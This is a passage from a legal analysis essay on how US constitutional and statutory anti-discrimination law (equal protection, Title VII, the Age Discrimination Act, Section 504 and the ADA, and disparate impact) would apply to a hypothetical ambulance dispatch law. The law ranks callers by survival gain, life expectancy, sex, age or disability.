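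In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court held 5–4 that Arizona had violated Title VII, although private insurers had supplied the sex-based tables. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the state had chosen the companies and made their terms part of its employees' compensation. An employer who could not find a nondiscriminatory insurer could run the plan itself or drop the lifetime option. The dissenters thought Congress had left insurance pricing to the states. A separate majority limited the remedy to benefits earned from later contributions, because recalculating earlier benefits would have been expensive.

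These rulings would not settle a constitutional challenge to the dispatch law. Title VII bars an employer from treating a worker differently because of sex, with a narrow exception for jobs that truly require one sex, so a good statistical reason is no defense. The Constitution lets a state defend treating the sexes differently by showing that doing so is substantially related to an important objective. *Manhart* still helps a caller because Stevens objected that a group average may be false of the person it disadvantages, and Ginsburg made the same objection in *Virginia*.

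*Norris* suggests that a government remains responsible for a sex-based table it chose to use, whoever wrote it. That would include a county that bought its ambulance software, even if every vendor used sex tables and the county said it had simply picked the best product available. In the dispatch example, this conclusion doesn't depend much on Title VII, because the county's own decision to rank callers with the table is government action.

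### A federal algorithm with separate scales

The federal government already uses software that scores men and women differently. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to build a system for assessing federal prisoners, and in 2019 the department introduced PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again or returned to custody within three years of release. It uses separate scales for men and women, and each sex has one scale for any new offense and another for violent offenses.

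PATTERN adds and subtracts points for factors such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programs. The men's and women's scales can assign different points for the same factor and use different cut-offs between minimum, low, medium and high risk. The rating affects how soon people leave prison, because those rated medium or high generally cannot use the time credits they earn in approved programs to move early to home confinement or supervised release.

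The usual argument for separate scales is that men reoffend more often than women with similar records. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same score on a common scale, and 45 of the men and 30 of the women are later arrested. The common scale would assign everyone a risk of 37.5%, which is too low for the men and too high for the women. Some low-risk women would lose the chance of early release because the men's higher arrest rate raised their estimated risk.

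The department measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In the department's 2019 report, the scales for any offense reached 0.80 for men and 0.79 for women, and the violent scales reached 0.78 and 0.77. PATTERN therefore ranked people about equally well within each sex. However, a 2021 review for the department found that the tool overestimated how often many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners would reoffend and underestimated violent reoffending for some prisoners of color, and splitting the scales by sex does not correct those errors.

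No court appears to have struck down the separate scales. Prisoners' lawsuits over the First Step Act have mostly concerned who can earn credits and how the Bureau of Prisons calculates them. The closest state decision, *State v. Loomis* (2016), accepted sex as an input to a sentencing tool because including it improved accuracy.

Suppose a man sued because the women's scale would have rated him low-risk and the men's scale rated him medium. He could cite *Craig*, since the government is using his sex to predict a crime he has not committed. The government would reply that Oklahoma relied on sex and age alone, whereas PATTERN also considers his own record and conduct, and that a common scale would overstate the danger from women. After *B. P. J.*, the government would probably have the stronger argument, but it would still have to explain why it could not use the differences in circumstance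 that account for part of the gap instead of sex.

### The sex-table rule

The state has better evidence for its dispatch table than Oklahoma had for its beer law. Death records are far more complete than arrest records, and saving years of life is an important objective. The state would cite *B. P. J.* for the principle that a rule need only fit in general, and for the latitude the Court gave legislatures on disputed medical questions.

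The sex table is hard to defend because men's and women's lifespans overlap so much. At 70, women live two years longer than men on average, but individual lifespans vary far more than that. By a rough estimate, a randomly chosen man of 70 will outlive a randomly chosen woman of 70 more than 40% of the time. Men who will outlive the average woman may well be the "especially large subclass" that Kavanaugh had in mind. The state could object that nobody knows in advance which men they are, but health records would identify some of them. The sex table ignores those records, so it gives a woman with heart failure 16.9 years and a man who still runs marathons 14.9.

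The benefit to the state is small. Suppose a 70-year-old man has a gain of 0.32 and a 70-year-old woman has a gain of 0.30. Under the age-only rule they score 5.12 and 4.80, and the ambulance goes to the man. Under the sex-table rule they score 4.77 and 5.07, and it goes to the woman. Over 100 such choices, the state would expect the sex-table rule to result in about two more deaths and 30 more years of life. The state could predict better by asking about serious illness, which bears on the particular caller.

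The sports ruling is also a poor match for dispatch. Separate teams give girls a chance to win that mixed teams would often deny them, and the relevant difference between the sexes shows in the sport itself. The sex table creates no such opportunity and moves men down the queue for a rescue they need just as much as women do. Part of the longevity gap also comes from habits, such as smoking, that many men don't share. A court would probably strike the rule down, though this is less certain than for the race-table rule.

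A medical use of sex would be much easier to defend. Software that gives nausea more weight as a sign of a heart attack in women than in men uses sex to interpret a symptom the caller has. The aim is to estimate each person's need correctly, and a man loses priority only when his symptom suggests less danger. That looks more like *Michael M.* than *Craig*, provided that the medical evidence is sound and the state checks that the separate weights improve predictions for both sexes.

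### Transgender status

*Skrmetti*, the 2025 decision on medical treatment for minors, and *B. P. J.* both left open whether laws that classify by transgender status receive a stricter test than rational-basis review. In *B. P. J.*, Kavanaugh wrote that the sports laws classify by biological sex, and that they would pass either intermediate scrutiny or rational-basis review even if they classified by transgender status. Justices Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett have said that rational-basis review should apply, while Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson favor a stricter test.

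The majority gave one example of a true transgender classification: a school that ran a mixed team but barred all transgender students from it. A dispatch rule that deducted points from every transgender caller would also be one. The level of scrutiny would then matter, although the state would need at least a legitimate purpose whichever level applied.

Dorf on Law's *The BPJ Majority Adopts the Bostock Dissenters' Methodology* (2026) criticizes the majority for moving too quickly between the claims about sex and transgender status. It argues that even if plaintiffs cannot seek exceptions from a valid sex classification, that would defeat only their sex claim, and the transgender status claim would need a separate answer.

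The justices all agreed that West Virginia's law did not violate Title IX, the federal ban on sex discrimination in education, though the dissenters relied on narrower grounds. The ruling upholds policies in 27 states without creating a nationwide rule (Walsh, 2026). The Court expressly left open whether schools may let transgender girls play on girls' teams. Lawsuits over policies that allow it remain unresolved in Connecticut, California and elsewhere (Sherman and Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court upholds state laws banning transgender girls and women*).

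The sex-table rule would require a legislature to decide which table applies to a transgender woman. If it chose sex at birth, she would get the lower male life expectancy, and under *B. P. J.* a court would treat the choice as a sex classification. She could not demand an exception by showing that the male average did not fit her well, so long as the table was lawful for callers in general. Her better argument, which any man in the queue could also make, would be that the state should not use sex to estimate how long a particular caller will live.

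## Age, disability and rational-basis review

Courts apply the lenient rational-basis test to government distinctions based on age or disability. A caller denied an ambulance because of age therefore has a much weaker constitutional claim than one denied it because of race or sex. Federal statutes protect older and disabled people better than the Constitution does, although the age statute exempts many rules written by elected legislatures.

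### Why age gets the lenient test

Robert Murgia, a Massachusetts state police officer, passed a demanding medical examination, and four months later the state retired him because he had turned 50. Nobody disputed that he could still do the job. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the retirement law.

The Court reserves strict scrutiny for laws that burden a fundamental right or single out a "suspect class", meaning a group whose history of mistreatment or political weakness calls for extra protection. It held that government employment is not a fundamental right. It also found that older people had faced some discrimination, but not the "purposeful unequal treatment" that racial minorities had. Everyone who lives long enough becomes old, so legislators who burden the old can expect to bear that burden themselves.

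Massachusetts examined its officers every year from age 40 to 50 and could have continued after that. The Court held that a state does not have to choose the best means, and that a law can pass rational-basis review even if it sorts people imperfectly.

The Supreme Court accepted a much looser fit in *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991). Missouri required its judges to retire at 70. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that most judges probably do not decline significantly by that age, and that the generalization "may not be true at all". The Court still upheld the rule, because voters could rationally have thought the risk of decline serious and the other ways of removing judges inadequate.

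O'Connor stated the principle more broadly in the Supreme Court's *Kimel v. Florida* (2000), writing that a state may use age as a proxy for other qualities even when the proxy is wrong about a particular person. An unusually fit 70-year-old therefore cannot win by showing that an average does not describe them, although that argument is largely why women who wanted to attend the Virginia Military Institute won their case. *Kimel* stopped state employees from suing their employers for damages under the federal law against age discrimination at work. Congress can override a state's immunity from such suits only to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, and the employment law prohibited far more than the amendment does.

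### The age-only rule

The state would defend the age-only rule as a way to save more years of life. Death records support that reasoning far better than any evidence supported Missouri's assumption that judges decline by age 70. A 70-year-old marathon runner could object, as Murgia did, that an age limit ignores individual fitness, but would lose as Murgia did because rational-basis review allows imperfect generalizations about age.

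A challenger might do better to attack the rule's purpose. In 100 choices between the 70-year-old and the 40-year-old, the rule causes about 15 more deaths, and she could argue that accepting more deaths to save more years of life is not a legitimate aim for a state. But under rational-basis review, a judge does not choose between two legitimate aims. The formula also counts a year of life equally at 70 and at 40, which makes it difficult to prove contempt for the old.

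A cruder rule would be harder to defend. Suppose the state always put callers aged 80 or over behind younger ones. An 80-year-old has about nine years left, so one with a gain of 0.60 would score 5.4 under the life-years formula, ahead of a 40-year-old with a gain of 0.10, who would score 4.1. The cut-off would reverse that order. Over 100 such choices, it would lose about 50 lives and 130 years of life, defeating the purpose that justified counting age. After *Gregory*, a court might still uphold it as a quick rule that works tolerably well overall. A court would be more likely to find it irrational to refuse to send an idle ambulance to an 80-year-old, though the state could still argue that the refusal saves money.

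### Where the test has had force

The best-known exception to this deference concerned disability. An organization wanted to open a group home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities in Cleburne, Texas. The city required a special permit and then refused to grant it, although hospitals, nursing homes, fraternity houses and apartment blocks in the same zone did not need one.

In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that classify people by intellectual disability. It reasoned that intellectual disability is often relevant to what government does, and that legislatures had recently passed many laws to help people with intellectual disabilities. It also feared that if it did apply intermediate scrutiny, it could not refuse the same protection to "the aging, the disabled, the mentally ill, and the infirm".

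But the justices examined each of the city's reasons and found that none justified requiring the permit. The council had cited the fears of neighbors, which could not justify unequal treatment. It worried that pupils at the junior high school across the street would harass the residents, yet about 30 children with intellectual disabilities already attended that school. It also cited crowding and the site's location on a flood plain, but it would have allowed the same crowding in a fraternity house and a nursing home on the same site. The Court concluded that the requirement rested on "an irrational prejudice".

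Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought the permit rule would surely have survived the ordinary rational-basis test, and that the Court was reviewing the city's rule more closely while denying that it was doing so. His reading is persuasive, since Missouri could not have met the standard that the city of Cleburne failed. It also leaves litigants unsure when a court will apply this closer review. *Cleburne* helps challengers most when a government treats one group worse than others who raise the same concerns.

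A dispatch law that deducted a point from every caller with an intellectual disability, whatever their health, would fit that description. A law that scored callers with Down syndrome using the shorter average life expectancy of people with the condition would be much more likely to survive review, because the state could cite death rates.

Justice John Paul Stevens asked whether a rational member of the disadvantaged group could ever approve of the law, and he could not believe that anyone in Cleburne's group home would. A 70-year-old might well approve of the age-only rule, particularly if she remembered being 40 or had grandchildren. A disabled caller seems less likely to approve of a deduction that bears no relation to her chance of survival.

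### The Age Discrimination Act

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, goes further than the Constitution by prohibiting age discrimination in any program that receives federal money. An ambulance service that takes a federal health grant would usually have to comply. *Kimel* does not bar this requirement, because Congress attached it to funds that states can refuse.

The act has wide exceptions. It permits actions that reasonably take age into account as a factor necessary to a program's normal operation or to a statutory aim, and the use of reasonable factors other than age. It also exempts programs established under laws that provide benefits or set participation criteria by age.

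The health department's regulations, in the eCFR's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Age in Programs or Activities* (1982), limit that last exemption to age distinctions that an elected, general-purpose legislature wrote into a statute or ordinance. If the legislature puts the age table in the dispatch statute, the state can argue that the act does not apply. If the statute only tells counties to save the most years of life, and a county or its vendor chooses the age table, the exemption does not cover the table. The regulations also cover discrimination through contracts, so buying the software from a company would not exempt the county.

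The county would then have to prove four things:

- It uses age to measure or approximate some other characteristic.
- It must measure that characteristic for the program to operate normally or to achieve a statutory aim.
- Age is a reasonable way to approximate it.
- Measuring it directly for each person is impractical.

The county could probably prove the first three, since age is a good guide to remaining years and the statute makes remaining years the aim. The fourth depends on technology. A call-taker with a few seconds cannot estimate how long someone with chest pain would otherwise live. Software with access to the caller's medical records might do so instantly, and as it improves, the county's excuse for relying on age would weaken. The county could then switch to the learned model, which does not take age as an input. But if that model disadvantaged older callers, each factor it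 used would need a "direct and substantial relationship" to the program's aim, which would be easier to show for a heart prescription than for a postcode.

Under the act, the county must justify its rule, whereas in a constitutional case the caller would have to discredit it. But enforcement is slow. A caller must normally complain to the department within 180 days of learning about the discrimination, and most complaints go to mediation first. If the department makes no finding within 180 days, she can sue after giving 30 days' notice. The act provides for suits to stop a violation, so it is more useful to a patient who expects to call again than to a family seeking compensation for a death.

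### Disability law and quality-adjusted life-years

Two disability statutes apply to the dispatch example, and neither exempts rules that a legislature wrote. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 covers programs that receive federal money, and Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) covers state and local governments. They matter most if the state considers the expected quality of a caller's remaining years as well as their number.

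Health economists do this with the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. They give each year of life a weight between 1, for full health, and 0, for death, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as seven. Adding the weight to the state's formula gives:

score = gain in survival chance × remaining life expectancy × quality weight

Suppose the state sets the weight for wheelchair users at 0.7, and two 40-year-olds, each with the usual 41.0 years left, need the same ambulance. The one who uses a wheelchair has a survival gain of 0.20 and scores 5.74. The one who can walk has a survival gain of 0.15, scores 6.15 and gets the ambulance. Over 100 such choices, the weight results in about five more deaths and 205 fewer years of life, but 41 more QALYs. The age-only rule at least gains years when it loses lives, whereas this rule loses both because the state rates some people's years as worse.

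The weights often come from surveys that ask the public to imagine having a disability, and people who have it commonly rate their own lives higher. Oregon ran into this problem when it tried to extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. It ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, partly by using a telephone survey about quality of life, and planned to pay for the first 587. In 1992 the federal health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused permission, saying the ranking undervalued the lives of disabled people and so conflicted with the ADA. The government approved a revised plan the following year.

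Congress later set its own limits in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which bars Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, from using cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as a threshold for coverage. The act also forbids the health secretary from using comparative research in Medicare coverage decisions in a way that treats extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as worth less. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 applies a similar ban when Medicare negotiates drug prices. These provisions bind federal programs and would not stop a state from scoring ambulance calls, but a legislature that added quality weights would be adopting an idea that Congress rejected.

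The health department's 2024 rule under Section 504 comes closer to the dispatch example. It covers medical treatment decisions and methods of assessing value, according to the National Health Law Program's *HHS Finalizes Rule to Strengthen Protections for People with Disabilities*. A program that receives the department's money may not refuse treatment because of bias or stereotypes about disability. It also may not ration care with a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability, such as one that gives wheelchair users a weight of 0.7.

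A federal court in Texas has since vacated part of that rule, though not on this point. Seventeen states sued over the rule in 2024. By August 2026 only Texas, Alaska and Florida remained in the case, and the Justice Department had effectively joined their side, according to AJMC's *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances* (2026). The court vacated the rule's integration provisions on September 23, as LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) reports. Those provisions required programs to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs, so that they would not be institutionalized unnecessarily. The judge acted after the Justice Department declined to defend its own rules, according to NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026).

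The September order left in place the sections on treatment decisions and value assessment, but they may not be secure. Disability Scoop's *Feds To Reconsider Rule Barring Disability Discrimination In Healthcare* (2026) reported in May that the department had begun to reconsider the rule and had postponed the deadlines for accessible websites. Without the rule, a caller could still sue under Section 504 and the ADA, but she would have to persuade a judge that the general ban on discrimination covers quality weights.

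Courts have also vacated parts of the department's 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care. Those parts concern gender identity, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). They do not include the section on software that supports decisions about patients' care. That section requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

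### Rankings that already count age

The national transplant network, which operates under a federal contract, stopped using race in its kidney formulas but still uses age. Since December 2014 it has scored adult patients by how long they are likely to live after a transplant, using age, diabetes, time on dialysis and any earlier transplant. Lower scores mean longer expected survival. For a patient over 25 who has no diabetes, no earlier transplant and no dialysis yet, the formula is:

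score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.130

A 40-year-old scores about 0.8 and a 70-year-old about 2.2. Diabetes raises the 40-year-old's score to about 1.5, the same as a 55-year-old without it. The fifth of patients with the lowest scores get priority for the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest. Most older patients therefore have little chance of getting those kidneys through this priority, but the score does not affect their place in line for other kidneys.

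The network had earlier considered reserving most kidneys for patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but dropped the idea after federal officials raised the Age Discrimination Act. Matching by age would have used age itself as a criterion, whereas the survival score uses age alongside medical facts to estimate survival, as the act's regulations allow.

The lung rules once disadvantaged children under 12. The network ranked patients aged 12 and over by urgency and expected benefit, but it generally offered an adult donor's lungs to younger children only after older patients in the area. It had too few young patients to estimate their survival well, and adult lungs often do not fit small children. On June 5, 2013, Judge Michael Baylson ordered the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, to stop applying the rule to Sarah Murnaghan, a 10-year-old with cystic fibrosis who was dying in a Philadelphia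 hospital. He found that Sarah was likely to show the rule discriminated against children and was arbitrary.

Baylson's order was temporary and relied on administrative law, so it did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. Five days later, the network let doctors request an exception for children under 12. Sarah received adult lungs on June 12, and another pair three days later when those failed. She survived, but the patients who would otherwise have been offered those lungs had no part in the lawsuit. A court that moved one caller up an ambulance queue would likewise affect callers who were not part of the case. The network has since gone much further in favoring young patients. Under the system it adopted in March 2023, being under 18 gives a lung patient 20 of a possible 100 points.

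When hospitals feared running out of ventilators in 2020, disability groups complained to the federal health department about state plans for rationing them. A 2010 Alabama plan had listed severe intellectual disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator and mentioned age as a possible reason. The department's civil rights director, Roger Severino, said the law protected people from "ruthless utilitarianism". That year his office settled complaints with Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah, and the states dropped or rewrote the disputed criteria. Utah also told hospitals not to consider patients' long-term life expectancy.

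If federal officials took the same position on ambulances, they would object to the use of remaining life expectancy, which every version of the dispatch law except the survival-only rule considers. But these were negotiated settlements, so no court decided whether the original plans were unlawful, and a later administration could take a different view.

Regulators have also assigned lower values to older people's lives when estimating the benefits of rules. In one estimate of the benefits of cleaner air published in 2002, the Environmental Protection Agency valued preventing the death of someone under 70 at $3.7 million and of someone older at $2.3 million. For a rule that prevented 1,000 deaths, 800 of them among people over 70, the discount would have cut the estimated benefit from $3.7 billion to about $2.6 billion. Critics called it the "senior death discount", and in May 2003 the agency's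 head, Christine Todd Whitman, abandoned it.

The discount would probably have passed rational-basis review. Its quick defeat supports the assumption in *Murgia* that older people can protect themselves through politics. They could do so in this case because the agency published the two figures. Voters are much less likely to discover an age weight in software that a county buys from a vendor.

### Whether a rule about who lives burdens a fundamental right

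All this assumes that the trait determines the test. A challenger could instead argue that rationing rescue calls for strict scrutiny whatever trait the state uses. The argument has four premises:

1. The Constitution protects life as a fundamental right.
2. A law that burdens a fundamental right for some people and not others must pass strict scrutiny, even if it does not single out a suspect class.
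3. A rule that sends the ambulance to someone else burdens the right to life of the caller who waits.
4. The life-years formula is not a narrowly tailored way to serve a compelling interest.

The first two premises are sound. The Fourteenth Amendment names life among the things a state may not take without due process, and *Murgia* lists fundamental rights as a separate route to strict scrutiny. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed the state to sterilize repeat thieves but not embezzlers. Thieves were not a protected class, but the law took away their ability to have children.

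In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers in Wisconsin had repeatedly recorded signs that a father was abusing his young son, Joshua, but had left the boy with him. The father then beat Joshua, causing permanent brain damage. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Due Process Clause limits what a state may do to people but does not oblige it to protect them from private violence. German courts, by contrast, recognize a constitutional duty to protect life.

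American courts have applied the same reasoning to ambulances. In 1984 a fire department dispatcher in Racine, Wisconsin, told Rena DeLacy, who was struggling for air, to breathe into a paper bag and did not send an ambulance. She died. In *Archie v. City of Racine* (1988), a federal appeals court held that the city had not violated the Constitution, because she had no constitutional right to rescue services.

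A challenger could argue that a state which chooses to offer rescue must offer it equally. The Court accepted this in a footnote to *DeShaney*, writing that a state may not selectively deny protection to disfavored minorities. But courts would still apply the ordinary equal protection tests, and for age that means rational-basis review. The challenger could also argue that rescue is important enough to be a fundamental right. In 1973, however, the Court refused to treat education as a fundamental right merely because it is important, and it would probably reach the same conclusion about ambulance services.

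A dispatch law does more than withhold government help. It also binds private ambulance companies, so it could force a crew that would have gone to a 70-year-old to go elsewhere. *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007) also concerned a government blocking patients from a possible rescue. The Alliance argued that terminally ill patients had a right to buy experimental drugs that had passed only the first stage of safety testing. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, but the full court reversed, 8–2, because it found no deeply rooted tradition of access to unproven drugs. Judge Judith Rogers, who had written the panel's opinion, dissented. She considered the right to try to save one's own life very old, and pointed out that the common law had long held people liable for preventing a rescue.

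The majority's reason does not apply neatly to ambulances, which are neither experimental nor unsafe, so a state that barred private crews from answering any caller over 70 would face a serious argument. The dispatch law is different because it diverts the crew to save someone else.

That difference also causes trouble for the fourth premise. When two callers need one ambulance, any rule makes somebody wait, so strict scrutiny would also apply to the survival-only rule and to "first come, first served." The state would argue that saving life is a compelling interest, and judges would have to decide whether the Constitution prefers more lives or more years. Courts have good reason to avoid that question and would very likely reject the argument at the third premise.

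In his *Murgia* dissent, Marshall proposed a less drastic approach, which the Court has never adopted. Courts would weigh the kind of classification, the importance of the benefit to the people denied it, and the strength of the state's reasons. Under that approach, an age rule for ambulances would need a better defense than an age rule for judges' retirement, though the state might well have one.

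### Fairness over a whole life

Govind Persad, a law professor at the University of Denver, argues in *Evaluating the Legality of Age-Based Criteria in Health Care* (2019) that an age criterion is lawful when it shares benefits fairly across people's lives. He reasons that someone who dies at 25 has missed most of the years a 70-year-old has already lived. He rejects the view that age discrimination is wrong in the way race discrimination is, because a preference for the young, unlike a racial preference, benefits everyone at the same stage of life. He also rejects leaving age criteria to officials' discretion.

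That last point has a transitional problem. A person who is 70 when the dispatch law takes effect never had priority under it at 40, so she would bear its disadvantage without having had its earlier benefit. Persad's argument also does not fully fit the state's formula, which counts only the years ahead. Under the learned model, a 30-year-old who is predicted to live two more years would rank below a 70-year-old with the same gain and 15 years left, even though the younger caller has lived far fewer years.

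Samuel Bagenstos, a University of Michigan law professor who later became the health department's general counsel, wrote *Who Gets the Ventilator?* (2020). He argued that rationing protocols violate the disability statutes when they lower a patient's priority because of an existing disability, even if the disability is only one factor. In his view, these seemingly technical protocols rest on judgments about whose life is worth more, and disabled people have had little say in them. Poor care and exclusion also shorten many disabled people's lives, so a formula based on life expectancy would penalize them again for the same mistreatment.

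Persad replied the same year, in *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic*, that ignoring medical evidence leads to more deaths, including among disabled people. The dispatch figures partly support him. Over 100 choices between a caller with a gain of 0.30 and one with 0.15, the survival-only rule saves about 30 people, whereas tossing a coin saves 22 or 23. That is a strong argument for counting the chance of survival, but it does not support counting the years that follow, where Bagenstos's objection is strongest.

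Even survival estimates can work against disabled people. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, warned of this problem in software that decides how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable crash. Disabled people are often missing from the data behind such software. If the ambulance model was trained on data from few patients who use breathing machines at home, it may treat their normal condition as a sign that they are beyond help. Moura also cautions against letting majority opinion set the standard, as when researchers survey large numbers of people about whom a car should spare. If a legislature chose its dispatch weights by poll, a court would probably allow this for age, but *Cleburne* would give someone challenging the disability weights an argument, since the Court held there that the public's fears and negative attitudes could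 not justify treating people worse.

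## Unequal results without sorting: disparate impact

The learned dispatch model never receives a caller's race, yet it gives Black callers lower average scores than White callers with the same need. Lawyers call an unequal effect on a group a disparate impact, whether or not anyone intended it. The Constitution does not forbid such effects by themselves. Several statutes do, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing those bans, and it now argues that a state discriminates when it makes companies prevent unequal effects.

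### Why the Constitution requires intent

The police department in Washington, D.C., screened applicants with a written test of vocabulary and reading. Between 1968 and 1971, 57% of Black applicants failed it, compared with 13% of White applicants. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court nonetheless ruled for the department. Justice Byron White wrote that a neutral law with a legitimate purpose does not violate equal protection just because it burdens one race more than another. The department had a good reason to want officers who read well, and it had been recruiting Black officers.

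White worried that the opposite rule would force courts to apply strict scrutiny to much of what government does, because many taxes, welfare rules and licensing laws fall harder on poor people, and therefore on Black Americans on average. The same worry applies to software, because a model trained on real records will nearly always produce different averages for different groups.

A challenger must therefore prove a discriminatory purpose, and officials rarely announce one. The Court explained how to look for it in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb with 27 Black residents out of 64,000, had refused to rezone a site for 190 units of subsidized housing. The Court listed several kinds of evidence, which would look something like this in a suit over the learned model:

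| Evidence of purpose | What it might be in the dispatch example |
|---|---|
| The size and pattern of the effect | Black callers wait longer at every level of need |
| The history behind the decision | The county used to station fewer crews in Black neighborhoods |
| The events leading up to it | The county adds postcodes to the model soon after residents force it to open a station in one of those neighborhoods |
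| Departures from normal procedure or priorities | The county skips an audit that it requires for all its other software |
| What officials said at the time | An email welcomes the effect on particular neighborhoods |

The challenger doesn't have to show that race was the only or main motive. Once race appears to have been one motive, the government must prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. The village won because it had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had handled the request in the usual way.

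Occasionally the effect is so stark that it proves a discriminatory purpose. In the 1880s San Francisco refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to all but one of about 80 others, and in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) the Court needed little other evidence to find discrimination. A gap of 0.13 between average ambulance scores is far less stark.

Helen Feeney's case settled whether officials must want a law's unequal effect, or only foresee it, for the law to count as intentional discrimination. Massachusetts ranked veterans who passed a civil service exam ahead of all other candidates, whatever their scores. Feeney got the second-highest score on a 1971 exam for a state job, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men, partly because the armed forces had long capped the number of women who could serve. Legislators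 could have predicted that the preference would mostly disadvantage women.

In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld the state's hiring preference for veterans. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a law is intentionally discriminatory only if the legislature chose it at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," the harm to a group. He thought the state had meant to reward veterans, and pointed out that the law also pushed many men who weren't veterans down the list. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, would have made the state prove that sex played no part, since it could have given veterans a few extra points but chose a method that largely shut women out of the best jobs.

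*Feeney* weakens the case of an 85-year-old woman who challenges the age-only rule on the ground that most people her age are women. The state knew that, but it adopted the rule to save more years of life.

### Keeping a model after an audit

Suppose the county buys the learned model in good faith, and an audit a year later reveals the gap between Black and White callers. If the county keeps using the model, its officials can no longer say they didn't know about the gap.

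Under *Feeney*, knowing that a rule has unequal results is not enough to make keeping it unconstitutional. But keeping a rule for a discriminatory purpose can be unconstitutional even if the government had no such purpose when it adopted the rule. In *Rogers v. Lodge* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against Burke County, Georgia, whose countywide elections dated from 1911. The lower courts had found that the system was neutral when Georgia adopted it, but that officials had maintained it to keep Black residents from winning seats.

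Proving such a motive is hard, even with excellent statistics. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a White police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After accounting for 39 other factors, the researchers found that defendants charged with killing White people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against McCleskey, 5–4. It said he would have had to show that the legislature enacted or maintained the death penalty because of its racial effect. An audit of dispatch software would face the same objection.

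The county's response to the audit therefore matters more than the audit. Suppose the vendor offers a free update that drops postcodes, predicts survival just as well and halves the gap. If the county refuses because it doubts the vendor's tests, it is probably acting in spite of the disparity. If it refuses without a reason and ignores its own policy of installing such updates, a court could start to infer that it is acting because of the disparity. Stewart accepted in a footnote to *Feeney* that inevitable harm can support a strong inference of purpose, but added that an inference is not proof.

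This doctrine gives officials an incentive not to test a county's model, because testing creates the record that a challenger would need. The incentive is limited, though, because a county that considered the alternatives and had good reasons for its choice can use the same record to defend itself.

### The statutes that reach effects

Congress has gone further than the Constitution in some fields. Title VII, the job discrimination statute, prohibits hiring methods that exclude one group more than another without good reason. The Supreme Court first read it that way in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina company, had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department, and then required a diploma and aptitude test scores for the better jobs without checking whether either predicted job performance. Congress wrote the principle into the statute in 1991.

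A Title VII disparate-impact case has three steps. The worker identifies a practice and shows that it causes a disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. The worker can still win by showing that another method would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refused to adopt it.

For the first step, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose an ambulance company uses software to screen applicants for paramedic jobs:

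| Group | Applicants | Advance to interview | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Black | 100 | 35 | 35% |

The ratio is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70, so the software fails. If 40 Black applicants had advanced, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the software would have passed.

The rule works badly with very small or very large numbers of applicants. If five of ten White applicants and three of ten Black applicants advance, the ratio is 0.60, but one more Black applicant advancing would raise it to 0.80. If 10,000 people of each race apply and the rates are 50% and 42%, the ratio of 0.84 passes, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Courts therefore look at statistical significance as well.

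The result also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If ambulances reach 95% of White callers and 85% of Black callers within eight minutes, the ratio of success rates is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 5% of White callers and 15% of Black callers wait longer, so Black callers are three times as likely to get a late ambulance. For a rescue service, the second comparison is surely more important.

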